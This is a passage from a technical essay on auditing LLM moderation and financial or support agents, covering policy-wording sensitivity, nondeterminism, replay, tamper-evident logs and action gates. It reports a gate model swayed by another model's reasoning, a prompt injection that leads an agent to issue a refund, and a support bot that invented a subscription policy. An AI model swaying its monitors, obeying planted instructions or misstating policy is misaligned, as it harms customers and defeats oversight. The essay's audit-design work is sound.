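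Asking the model for its reasons does not restore the list. Majumdar and colleagues had two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, quote the policy to support their decisions. About 40% of the rules never appeared in either model's answers. Some of those rules were probably irrelevant to the test posts. A model can also cite a rule that had little influence on its decision.

Chance and Chang found a reason to be wary of such explanations. They tested how models handle reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. When they added definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" to the prompt, the models' explanations used words from the definitions for both verdicts, and words from the definition of reclaimed use became prominent even in explanations of why a post was derogatory.

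Inspection therefore shows less than it did for the rule engine. Lawyers and policy staff can read the platform's policy and confirm that it is lawful and sensible, but they need separate evidence that the model follows it.

### Rewording a policy without changing it

If a model applied a policy's meaning, rewording the policy without changing that meaning would not change any decisions. Palla and colleagues tested this on 2,115 requests that users typed into a music platform's playlist generator. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, several versions of the same policy. Accuracy averaged 78.90% with a version that had altered punctuation and 78.97% with a more concise one, but the two versions led to different decisions on some of the same requests. As with the equally accurate credit models, nearly equal accuracy is weak evidence that individual users would get the same treatment.

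Weng and colleagues measured the effect more carefully. Their models judged records of AI agents' behaviour instead of social media posts, but the task has the same form: read a policy and one case, then answer "safe" or "unsafe". Three annotators checked that each rewording preserved the policy's meaning in six respects, including its scope, exceptions and burden of proof. Because a model can change its answer even when nothing in the prompt has changed, the researchers subtracted that background rate:

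$$\Delta_{\text{flip}} = P_{\text{flip}} - P_{\text{jitter}}.$$

Here $P_{\text{flip}}$ is the share of verdicts that change after rewording, and $P_{\text{jitter}}$ is the share that differ between identical runs at temperature zero. Another test replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts.

| Model | Identical reruns that disagree | Extra changes from equivalent wording | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
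|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Rewording the policy without changing its meaning had a statistically significant effect on Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini. The effect reached 10.4% for Gemini when the sentence structure changed. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol showed no extra sensitivity to wording, although its identical reruns still disagreed fairly often. Rates in everyday use may well be lower, because the researchers deliberately included many ambiguous cases.

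Weng and colleagues' figures suggest that the judge models respond much more strongly to real policy changes than to cosmetic ones, although the paper concludes that the two effects are comparable. For the three models with a significant wording effect, changing the policy from strict to lenient altered roughly 5 to 20 times as many verdicts as rewording it did, and across all five models only one of 516 changed verdicts went in the wrong direction. The verdicts clearly depend on what the policy says, but a few per cent also depend on how someone happened to phrase it, which is a problem for a safety case.

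Even administrative text in a policy can affect a model's verdicts. When the researchers added version numbers, audit times and similar details, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from "safe" to "unsafe". Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. A platform should still number its policy versions, but it would be wise to record the numbers in the log rather than the prompt.

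How the models ranked by sensitivity also depended on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four smaller models under the first policy and the most sensitive under a second one. A platform therefore has to run this test on its own policy and repeat it after each edit. Suppose 30 verdicts change when it reruns 1,000 old posts under the unchanged policy, and 80 change under a tidied-up version. The tidying accounts for about 50 changed decisions, and someone should review them before release.

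*Case as Judge* (2026) describes a design that decides each post by a vote among similar past cases instead of asking a language model for the verdict. Software converts the post into structured notes and finds similar cases. Each case that is similar enough counts as one vote for its current label, and staff change the policy by relabelling cases. The design is easier to inspect because reviewers can list the precedents, though they can't read the similarity measure in the same way. It also brings back the risk from the Colombian cartoon, since one wrongly labelled precedent can affect every post that resembles it.

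### Changing a policy on purpose

Platforms adopt language models partly because they can change the policy by editing text, but models do not reliably follow such edits. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 265 images, each under several policies. For example, a medical policy might permit a nude image that a family policy would block. The paired score gives a model credit only when it responds correctly to a change of policy on the same image. A model that ignored the policy could still judge about half the cases correctly, but its paired score would be zero.

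| Model | Accuracy | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 72.1 |

Song and colleagues trained the last model, a small one, on pairs of policies with opposite outcomes for the same image. It was only 4 points more accurate than Gemini but more than 20 points better on the paired score. An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown most of that difference. People who took the same test were about 89% accurate, so the images were not too ambiguous to judge.

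Models have particular trouble when a policy permits something offensive. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, wrote four sets of rules for different settings. The rules for shopping reviews banned all insults, while the rules for live chat during video game contests allowed most of them. When GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, applied the shopping rules, 72% of the comments it flagged were violations, compared with only 51% under the chat rules. Some of that drop is expected, because a more permissive policy leaves fewer violations to find, but nearly half of the chat comments it flagged were still allowed.

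A good overall score can also hide a failure on one part of a policy. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) separated three questions that moderation policies often combine: whether the wording is offensive, whether the author intends harm, and whether the text gives usable instructions for causing it. On one set of chatbot conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 99% of the texts labelled unsafe overall. When asked only about harmful intent, it identified 16% of the texts labelled as showing it. The researchers derived the intent labels from another model's scores, so labelling errors may explain part of the gap.

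Some specialised safety models barely respond to a new policy. Llama Guard 4 comes with its own categories of harm. When Majumdar and colleagues replaced them with Bluesky's policy, the model's F1 score on random posts rose from 0.14 to 0.24, while the general-purpose model it was based on scored 0.44. Chance and Chang tried a smaller edit with ShieldGemma, which does accept a written policy. They added a statement that reclaimed slurs are allowed. The model's estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, as intended, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. An edit that protects one group of users can therefore let through some of the abuse aimed at them.

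### Different models, different readings

Two competent models can apply the same policy differently. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually agreed about the Bluesky posts, but Gemma tended to label a post rude where Qwen applied an exception and labeled it safe. Two of the researchers independently reviewed the disagreements and often differed on which decision was better. For posts that one model labeled rude and the other safe, they preferred the same decision only 40% of the time.

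Some of this variation therefore comes from the policy itself, and a better model would not remove it. A platform that wants to treat everyone the same has to choose one reading of the policy and write it down. Platforms used to make that choice in annotators' guidelines and training sessions. If a platform leaves the choice to the model, switching to another supplier can change the reading without anyone noticing.

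In Weng and colleagues' test, pairs of models agreed on 63% to 88% of verdicts. For any two models, fewer than a fifth of the cases where rewording changed at least one model's verdict were cases where it changed both. A wording that proved stable with one model therefore needs a new test with the next.

Chance and Chang found much greater differences with reclaimed slurs. They compared eight systems, mostly from 2024, on 300 posts labelled by members of the communities concerned. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, and got results from −0.10 to 0.30. WildGuard, which its developers built for chatbot conversations rather than social media, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. The systems did worst on a slur reclaimed within Black communities. The annotators had assumed that each post's author belonged to the group,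 which a platform often can't know. Chance and Chang conclude that whether a post with a reclaimed slur stays up depends more on the platform's choice of supplier than on its stated policy.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Identical reruns in Weng and colleagues' test gave different results even at temperature zero, probably because of the rounding differences that Thinking Machines Lab traced to server load.

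A chip may have to add thousands of numbers to compute one value inside the network. When many requests arrive at once, each of the chip's cores can handle a whole sum. When there are only a few, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds the partial results. Suppose the chip kept only three significant digits and had to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. One core would round 1004 back to 1000 each time it added a 4, and finish with 1000. Two cores would get 1000 and 8, and their total of 1008 would round to 1010. The real differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens (words or parts of words) the program picks next.

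The lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". Once the answers had diverged, each new token depended on different preceding text.

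The lab fixed this by adding the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For a sum over 1,000 items, its program always uses three blocks of 256 and one of 232, whereas ordinary software might vary the number of blocks with the load. With this fix, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version.

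A moderation verdict may be a single word, so it has fewer chances to diverge between runs than a biography. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) found that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 vary noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly move. If the model gives "remove" a probability of 0.99, it will almost certainly give the same verdict next time, but at 0.50 it might not. Verdicts are therefore least stable on borderline posts, which are probably also the posts users are most likely to appeal. A model that writes out its reasoning before the verdict has many more opportunities to diverge.

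#### Hardware and number formats

Batch size is only one source of variation. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran the same models at temperature zero on two types of graphics chip, with two or four chips and three batch sizes. They used a common 16-bit number format, which rounds more coarsely than the 32-bit format. On competition maths problems, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 configurations. With 32-bit numbers, the variation disappeared on that test and nearly disappeared on the others. They propose storing the model's weights in 16 bits to save memory but calculating in 32.

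Even switching between two 16-bit number formats can change a model's output. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, kept the hardware and prompt fixed and found that between 49% and 100% of outputs differed between the formats, depending on the model and task. The practical results were often more stable than the text. When one small model wrote computer programs, only 26% of the programs were identical in both formats, but 98% of the programs had the same test result. But on maths problems, 19% of the same model's answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. A platform that tests for repeatability should therefore compare verdicts as well as text.

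Du and colleagues also tried a fix that needs less computation. It redoes the last step of the calculation in 32-bit precision when the two most likely tokens are almost tied. This added less than 4% to the response time and made many more outputs identical. The benefit vanished when the server handled eight or more requests together, so the fix would not help a busy platform much.

#### What a platform can claim

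A platform that runs its own model can claim determinism for one stated configuration, which has to cover the weights, software, chips, number format and fixed order of addition. A platform that buys answers from an outside supplier usually can't check these things and has to rely on stored responses for replay. An agent would add variation with every tool call.

A deterministic model is guaranteed to make the same decision only when the input is identical. If two users make the same joke in slightly different words, the model may keep one comment and remove the other, and will do so every time. The platform therefore still needs other evidence that it treats similar posts alike.

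### What an outsider can check under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives people outside the platform a partial record of these decisions. Under Article 17, a platform that removes or restricts a post must send the post's author a statement of reasons. The statement must describe the restriction and the facts behind it, and name the law or platform rule that the post broke. It must also disclose any use of automated tools to find the post or decide the case, and explain how to challenge the decision. Article 24(5) requires all but the smallest online platforms to send their statements, without personal data, to the European Commission's public database.

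A researcher can use the database to count restrictions by platform, date and stated ground, or to find the share of decisions a platform reports as fully automated. A sudden jump in removals might indicate a new policy or a faulty model. Majumdar and colleagues cite research on these disclosures as evidence that major platforms increasingly rely on automation.

The same researcher can't check whether a particular decision was right, because the database doesn't include the post. The Act doesn't require the platform to identify the model or reproduce the prompt in its statement, and "fully automated" can mean a word list, an image bank or a language model. The platform files no statement for posts it leaves alone, so the database can't show what the system missed or whether a near-identical post stayed up. If the Act had covered the Colombian cartoon case, the database might have shown hundreds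 of removals on the same ground without revealing that they all involved one picture.

The person who wrote the post is in a better position, since she has both the post and the stated reason. But the reason may depend on which model was used. Qwen often labelled adult content as pornography where Gemma chose "sexual" or "figurative", so models from two suppliers could impose the same restriction on different grounds. She also can't tell whether a second run would have kept her post.

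The platform could answer that question from its own records. For each decision, it can store the post as the model received it, the full prompt, the model version and settings, the raw answer and the action taken. Palla and colleagues recommend a "prompt genealogy", a history of every change to the prompt and the reason for it. They worry that documenting every small edit would be too much work, but version control software can record the edits automatically. Most of the work is retesting the policy after each edit.

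With these records, an auditor could confirm which answer led to the removal and then run the post through the model again, say, 20 times. If the model answers "remove" 11 times and "keep" nine times, the platform learns that the model was about as likely to keep the post as to remove it, which the post's author could not have learned from the statement of reasons.

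## Replaying and auditing an agent's decisions

A moderation model reads one post and gives one answer, so an auditor can send it the same post 20 times and count how often it gives each answer. An agent makes several choices before it decides, and each choice changes the information it has for the next one. Two runs can therefore reach the same decision on different evidence, and an auditor who compares only the decisions will not notice the difference.

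### A fraud alert, step by step

Suppose a bank's fraud system flags a £9,000 payment from a customer to a company she has never paid before, and an agent investigates the alert. The agent can look up the customer's profile, check a name against sanctions lists and calculate a risk score. It must then choose "dismiss", "investigate" or "escalate". Khatchadourian uses these tools and decisions for one of the two tasks in *Replayable Financial Agents*.

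The program around the model runs a loop:

1. It sends the model the alert, the bank's instructions and a description of each tool.
2. The model returns either a tool request, such as a sanctions check on the company's name, or a final answer.
3. If the model returned a request, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the text.
4. The program sends the longer text back to the model, and repeats this until it gets a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps.
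5. A parser, a small program that looks for one of the permitted labels, turns the final answer into a decision.

In the lender's hybrid system, a decision was one calculation on inputs that other software had collected. In the agent system, the model also chooses which inputs to collect. With three tools and at most five calls, there are 364 possible sequences of tool names, including the empty one. A full path also includes the search terms the model writes, so nobody can list every path.

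Small variations add up over a run. If the model makes its usual choice 90% of the time at each of five points, the whole run follows the usual path only 59% of the time. Many departures are harmless, such as checking sanctions before the profile instead of after it. But if the agent checks the customer's name and not the company's, it has missed the check that mattered, even if it dismisses the alert as usual.

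### How to replay a run

The bank first lists what it will hold fixed: the alert, the model version, the instructions, the tool definitions, the parser, the step limit and the data behind the tools. Its log should contain the settings it actually sent to the model. In Khatchadourian's first study, the logs recorded a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the requests did not include that setting.

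The bank must also decide whether the agent's tools will use live or stored data during a replay. If the agent searches the live sanctions list again, a different result may be due to an update to the list. If the bank supplies stored responses instead, the agent may make a query that has no stored response, so the bank needs to decide in advance how to handle that, for example by stopping the run.

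During each run, the program stores every model and tool response in order, with the request that produced it. Each retry gets its own entry, because otherwise a later success could hide a failed sanctions check. The program also has to store the raw final answer separately from the label that the parser took from it.

The bank then chooses how closely two runs have to match.

| Level of comparison | Two runs match if | A difference this level misses |
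|---|---|---|
| Decision | Both dismiss the alert | One run never checked sanctions |
| Tool names in order | Both also made the same kinds of lookup in the same order | One run searched for the customer, the other for the company |
| Names and arguments | Both also searched for the same things | The sanctions list changed between the runs |
| Names, arguments and results | Both also got the same responses | The model interpreted the responses differently |

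Finally, a reviewer examines the cases that differ. If the agent reached the same decision by a different path, the reviewer checks whether it consulted different evidence or only changed the order of its lookups. If the decision changed but the path did not, the reviewer checks the arguments, the responses and the parser.

### What a recorded replay proves

If a recorded replay reaches the same decision, the record contains enough to reproduce the run, and the surrounding code still handles the stored responses as it did before. The match does not show whether the model would answer the same way again, because the replay uses the stored responses instead of running the model.

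A replay that takes every step from the record can't test a repair to a tool. Suppose an agent once paid the wrong account and the bank has since added an account check to the payment tool. If the replay supplies the tool's old response, the new check never runs. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) therefore lets the tester choose which steps come from the record and which run live.

Chawla and Koul built six small incidents, including a mistaken refund and a payout to a substituted account, and made 192 small changes to the corrected tools. Tests that replaced every step with its stored response detected none of the changes. Tests that supplied the model's first response from the record and ran the tool live detected 51. Of the other 141 changes, 110 made no difference on the recorded input and 31 altered only details that the tests deliberately ignored. None of these 141 changes let the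 original unsafe action through. The models were simulated, so these results apply to the code around an agent and not to its choices.

Running a tool live during a replay is risky if the tool can take actions, because an auditor could freeze a customer's account a second time. The auditor should connect such tools to a test system. In September 2026, *NovaFabric* reported that its software used stored model responses during a replay but still called the tools again, and only two of ten tool-using workloads ran to the end. The October *NovaFabric* report says the software has since been changed so that it can supply recorded results for many tools and stops with an error if the replay departs from the record.

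### What only a live rerun can test

To find out whether the agent would dismiss the alert again, the bank has to call the model again, and more than once. Suppose the agent dismisses this alert 90% of the time and escalates it 10% of the time. If the runs are independent, $k$ runs all agree when every one dismisses or every one escalates, so the chance of a unanimous result is

$$0.9^k + 0.1^k.$$

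If an agent escalates a case in 10% of runs, the chance that all runs give the same decision falls from 73% for three runs to 12% for 20, even though the agent is no more variable. A bank that compares two agents therefore has to run both the same number of times. Three runs are a weak test in any case, because an agent that tossed a coin between two decisions would give a unanimous result a quarter of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one escalation, the bank needs 29 runs.

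#### When the model no longer exists

A bank that uses a supplier's model may lose the ability to do live reruns when the supplier retires it. Khatchadourian's first study used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists both as retired on 15 June 2026, about 13 months after the date in their version names. Requests to them on Anthropic's own platforms now fail. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model and has committed to preserving the weights, but customers can't currently use the retired models' weights.

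A provider can also remove a setting that a replay depends on. Starting with the version of 21 October 2026, Anthropic's API rejects any request that sets a temperature. A bank whose replay instructions specify temperature zero can't follow them under that version.

A recorded replay still works after the model is retired, because it needs only the stored responses. To keep live reruns possible, the bank could use an open model and keep its own copy of the weights. Otherwise, it should rerun a sample of alerts every month while the version is available, and use the notice period before retirement to rerun any decision a customer is disputing. It should also log the version name returned with each response, which may differ from the one it requested.

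An agent's old logs can't show what a replacement model would have done. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) interrupted software-repair agents partway through a task, rebuilt their working environment and had a different model continue. When the switch came 30% of the way through, the new model's next action differed from the log in 74% to 77% of runs. When the original model continued instead, its next action differed in 35% of runs for one model and 6% for the other. After an early switch, only 3% to 8% of the remaining situations in the log still applied.

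Gonuguntla used two small Qwen models, and coding agents have far more possible actions than a fraud-investigation agent with three tools, so the fraud agent would probably diverge less. But its old trace would still lack results for searches the old model never made, so the bank has to run the new model on the alert, ideally with the customer data and sanctions list as they stood on the day.

### How often agents repeat themselves

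Two studies by Khatchadourian measured how consistently financial agents repeat their behavior when given the same case. Both used the Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness (DFAH), software that runs a case several times and compares the records of those runs. The main tasks were 50 invented transaction alerts and 50 invented errors in financial data. For each data error, the agent had to fix it, escalate the case or quarantine the affected record.

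The first study analyses 2,957 runs of seven models, with three or eight runs per case. It counts a case as repeated only if every run agrees. On the transaction alerts, Claude Sonnet 4 used the same set of tools in all three runs of all 50 cases, but reached the same decision every time in only 41. GPT-OSS 20B repeated its path more often than its decision, calling the same tools in the same order on 46 of the alerts and reaching the same decision on 43. Granite 3.3 repeated its path in every case, but only because it never called a tool.

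A flaw in the parser makes some decisions in Khatchadourian's first study hard to interpret. When the parser found no permitted label in the model's answer, it filled in the last one on the list, which was "investigate" for alerts and "quarantine" for data errors. The records do not distinguish these defaults from the model's own decisions. In one case, about a negative trade price, all three recorded decisions for Claude Sonnet 4 were "quarantine", although the model had called the escalation tool in the first run and not in the other two. The model may have chosen "quarantine" each time, or the parser may have supplied the label.

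*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) removed that problem by excluding any case with an invalid record. On 23 July 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each worked through the 100 cases three times, and the software recorded the arguments and results of tool calls as well as the tool names. Of the 600 runs, 570 were usable.

| Average agreement across runs | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
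| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tool names in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Names, arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

These percentages can't be compared with the first study's, because agreement here means the share of a case's runs that match its most common result. If two of three runs dismiss an alert, the case scores 67%, whereas the first study would count it as a failure. The lowest possible score with three runs is 33%, so the 45% agreement for full paths is not far above the minimum.

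Under the first study's stricter measure, Claude Sonnet 5 would have repeated its decision on between 83% and 91% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 did so on 82% and 84% of cases in the two tasks, so the newer model may be only slightly more consistent. The averages imply that in at least 65% of Claude Sonnet 5's cases, all three decisions were identical but the full paths differed.

#### One data error, three runs

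Case DQ-003 concerned a security with a missing identifier. In all three runs, Claude Sonnet 5 fetched the error details, consulted reference data, searched earlier fixes and called the tool that passes a case to a person. It decided "escalate" each time.

| | Search of earlier fixes | What it returned |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | A pattern name ending in "corporate_actions" | Nothing |
| Runs 2 and 3 | A pattern name ending in "lookup" | An entry about 50 earlier cases that ended in escalation |

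Agreement is 100% for decisions and for tool names but only 33% for full paths. The escalation tool requires a reason, and the model worded it differently in every run. If that text is ignored, two of the three paths match. A bank should therefore compare names, account numbers and search terms exactly, and treat free text separately. The wording differences probably don't matter, but run 1 used different search terms and so escalated the case without the precedent that the other two runs had found.

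An older case, DQ-030, is more worrying. Gemini 2.0 Flash's decision was "escalate" in all three runs, but it called the escalation tool in only one. If a bank's software acts on the tool call and not on the decision label, two of the three escalations would never have reached a person.

Khatchadourian wrote the cases, and no independent expert judged which differences in path were important. The studies show that paths vary much more than decisions, but they therefore don't show how often the variation leads to a wrong decision. Giving the model less choice seems to make its runs more repeatable. In a separate test where every case required the same four lookups, two small local models repeated their decisions, arguments and results exactly across eight runs in all 99 usable sets.

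### When every record has the same gap

Agreement between records does not show that they are complete, because they may all lack the same step. Khatchadourian tested this in September 2026 with 48 runs, in which two small models worked through eight accounting cases three times each. On each case, each model made the same decisions and followed the same full path all three times. Khatchadourian then made two altered copies of every record, one without the first tool call and one without any tool calls. Agreement stayed at 100% in both sets of copies because every record had been altered in the same way.

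A check for required tools caught 24 of the 48 damaged records in each copy but missed the other 24 because the tools were optional in those cases. Comparing the records with a second log, which the program wrote as each tool finished, exposed all 48. But the same program wrote both logs, so a fault that affected both could have gone unnoticed. The bank could do better by comparing its agent's trace with the sanctions provider's own record of searches.

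In the same test, the rules required escalation for any difference of 1,000 cents or more, but Granite 4.1 answered "investigate" for a difference of 2,000 cents in all three runs. It scored perfectly on agreement between runs, and only a comparison with the written rule revealed the error.

#### Event-sourced logs

Most programs keep their current state in memory or a database and write a log on the side, so a step can affect the state without appearing in the log. An event-sourced program works the other way round. It stores an ordered list of events and calculates the state from them:

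$$s_n = f(s_{n-1}, e_n),$$

where $s_n$ is the state after event $e_n$. For the fraud alert, the events might be "alert opened", "profile received", "sanctions result received" and "alert dismissed". If the sanctions result is missing from the list, it is missing from the case file that the agent works from too.

*The Log is the Agent* applies this design to agents. Each event records which component produced it and which earlier event triggered it, so an auditor can trace a statement in a report back to the model call behind it. A demonstration run on three companies produced 671 events, including records of 103 model calls and 48 tool calls.

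The software offers two kinds of replay, permissive and strict. Permissive replay makes a fresh model call whenever a request no longer matches the log, for example because someone has edited the instructions. An auditor could then mistake a partly new run for a reproduction. Strict replay compares the events one by one and stops at the first difference. It also exposes code that reads the clock directly, which the design forbids but does not prevent.

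Stored files are useful for an audit only if the auditor can find the relevant ones. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) gave a language model 44 records of agents that develop trading strategies, and limited how many files it could look up. When the files were arranged by stage and linked to one another, the model found all the requested evidence and the replay reproduced all 44 decisions. When the same files were unarranged, it found 43% of the evidence and the replay reproduced none of the decisions. Mandl and colleagues similarly recommend linking the input, the tool calls, the final check and the resulting state, so that an auditor can see why the process accepted a result.

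#### Tamper-evident records

An employee could still change a record after a complaint. The software in *NovaFabric* protects against this in three ways. A digital signature reveals any change made after the key holder signed the record. A timestamp from an outside authority proves that the record existed by a certain time. An append-only log combines the fingerprints of all records, pair by pair, into one fingerprint. Outsiders can keep a copy of this combined fingerprint, and if the bank later removes a record, the log's fingerprint will no longer match their copy.

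None of these measures guarantees that the record is true. Whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and if a run was never logged, the log shows no gap. The recorder is also designed to drop events rather than delay the agent. In tests, it captured every expected model call but only about 65% of the kinds of evidence that the test scenarios should have produced. Losing a few events may be acceptable for a research assistant, but a bank would do better to make the agent wait for a complete log entry before it can dismiss an alert.

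### Did the replay restore the same situation?

When part of a replay runs live, the tester has to restore everything that part depends on, and copying the files and databases may not be enough. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, examined this with 71 failed agent runs from AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. They reran the agents' old code four times per run, without calling a model, and compared the printed output, the database changes and the final test results.

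With the documented settings, 42 of the 71 runs matched on all three. When Liu and Lu also reset the random number generator before every step, 68 matched. Most of the difference was trivial. In 25 runs, the replay printed different text about when a login expired, but at least 24 of those still ended with the same database and test result. When they ignored the printed text, the gap between the two methods shrank from 26 runs to four.

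In those four, the test results were the same, but the databases contained different entries, including different password reset codes. A bank would have missed these differences if it compared only final decisions, and it would have rejected many good replays if it required identical text.

One run matched on all three checks under both methods, but the two reconstructions still differed. The agent had logged in 20 times. One method recreated 20 different login tokens, while the other produced the same token each time. Liu and Lu then added a few steps that logged out and tried the first token again. It still worked in one reconstruction but not in the other. The record had omitted the list of cancelled tokens, which nothing in the original run depended on. The study covers one old version of AppWorld and agents built on a single 2024 model, so it can't show how common such problems are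 elsewhere.

Checking restored copies against one another does not show whether they match the original run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 situations from a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and restored each one five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 situations when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed.

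The saved copies did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers, so each copy restarted the sequence from the beginning. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp stored the position too, all 24 matched. The final scores had matched even before this fix, so a test of outcomes alone would have missed the fault. Before a bank relies on a restored situation, it should continue the run unchanged and check that it matches the original trace.

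### Stated reasons and logged checks

An agent usually explains its decision with a statement such as "The company is not on any sanctions list and the amount is normal for this customer." The model wrote this explanation, which can be wrong about what happened earlier in the run. The trace might show that the agent searched only for the customer's name, or that the sanctions tool returned an error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls a tool's response an observation and the model's statement about it an interpretation. The observation is better evidence because the tool produced it and the auditor can compare it with the sanctions provider's records.

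Asking the model for its reasons after a complaint is weaker still. The new call has only the text the auditor supplies, so the answer is another interpretation of the transcript. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes this from replay, which re-evaluates a decision on its recorded inputs.

Stated reasons may also influence software meant to check them. In one *DFAH-Bench* test, a model gating another model's requests approved 18 of 20 that were based on an expired offer when it could read the other model's reasoning, but only one of 20 when it could not. A second gate model refused all 40. The test used a single selected task, and removing the reasoning also shortened the input, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

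A log entry can prove that the sanctions check returned "no match" for one spelling of the company's name, but not that the result influenced the model. The bank can test whether it did by restoring the run to that point, changing the response to "match" and letting the agent continue, repeating this several times. If the agent still dismisses the alert in most runs, the check had little effect on the decision.

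A similar method can find the step that caused a mistake. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer service agent that reads a message with hidden instructions, decides to give a refund and then issues it. The call that issues the refund only carries out a decision made in the previous step. Language models are poor at finding the decisive step in such transcripts, and the best result on a benchmark Shah cites was about 14%.

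Shah's method keeps the run unchanged up to a chosen step, has the model choose again from there, and repeats this many times. Suppose the bank's agent wrongly dismissed an alert. Rerunning from the sanctions search leads to escalation in 40% of runs, but rerunning from any later step almost never does. The search is the last point at which a different choice could have changed the decision, so the bank should look there for the cause. Shah has checked the method only on artificial examples with known causes. The method also needs many new calls to the original model, so the bank has to investigate before the supplier retires it.

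## Limiting what an agent can do

A firm usually traces an agent's mistake only after losing money to it. The firm can limit such losses in advance by restricting the agent's tools and placing a gate between the model and the systems that move money. The model may still behave unpredictably, but the firm can then prove an upper limit on how much the agent can lose.

### How the choices multiply

The lender's rule engine has only three outcomes. Suppose an online shop gives an agent eight tools for handling complaints. The agent can look up an order, read the customer's file, track a delivery, search the refund policy, pay a refund, issue store credit, send a message and close the case. If it can make up to ten calls in a run, the number of possible sequences of tool names, including the empty one, is

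$$\sum_{k=0}^{10} 8^k = \frac{8^{11}-1}{7} = 1{,}227{,}133{,}513.$$

An auditor who read one sequence a second would need about 39 years. A ninth tool would more than triple the number.

This count leaves out the arguments to each tool call. A refund tool that accepts any amount up to $100, in whole cents, for any of a million orders allows ten billion different calls. The number of possible messages is far larger.

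The shop doesn't need the list, because looking up an order twice does no harm and a refund costs the same whichever lookups came before it. If the shop can show that the agent never pays out more than a fixed amount in a day, that one claim covers all 1.2 billion sequences.

### Bounding the actions again

The shop can restore a bounded action space in five steps:

1. List the tools the job requires and remove the rest. An agent that handles complaints has no need to pay suppliers.
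2. Give every argument a type. A refund request must name an order that belongs to the customer in the conversation, and one or more items from that order. Ordinary code then looks up the price and returns the money to the card that paid, so the model chooses neither the amount nor the destination.
3. Set a limit for each action and another for the total.
4. Separate reading from writing. The agent can look things up freely, but a gate checks any call that moves money, changes a record or sends a message.
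5. Require an employee's approval for anything the shop can't undo.

With the second step alone, a customer who bought three items can receive only seven different refunds, one for each combination of items, whereas the untyped tool allowed ten billion calls.

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a design that fixes an agent's permissions before a run begins. A "contract" names the person the agent acts for, the permitted actions, the policy version and the period of validity. In the paper's example, an agent must fetch two weeks of prices for a share. It requests four permission patterns, the software resolves these into 13 specific permissions, and the run uses two. The paper presents this as a narrowing, but 11 of the permissions were unused in that run. A firm should therefore review the resolved list as well as the request.

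If the same agent tried to place an order with a broker, the gate would block and log the attempt, and nothing that followed from the blocked request could change any data. Only the component that carries out approved actions holds the passwords and keys, so the agent has no credentials for calling the broker directly. A malicious web page can still mislead the model, but the misled model can take only the actions in the contract. In a small prototype, the checks and records added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal run.

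#### Messages are actions too

Replying to customers is a support agent's most ordinary permission, but it can cause harm even though a reply moves no money. CMSWire describes how "Sam", the support agent of the coding company Cursor, told developers that a subscription covered only one device. No such policy existed, and the false statement led to cancelled subscriptions.

A reply can also legally bind the firm. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay, and a Canadian tribunal held it liable. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses the case and argues that customers can reasonably rely on a chatbot that appears under the company's brand in an official role.

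The shop could let its agent write freely about deliveries but require it to use approved sentences for anything about refunds or policy, with the amounts filled in from the shop's records. Customers would get stiffer replies, but the agent could no longer invent a refund policy.

### Five hundred permitted refunds

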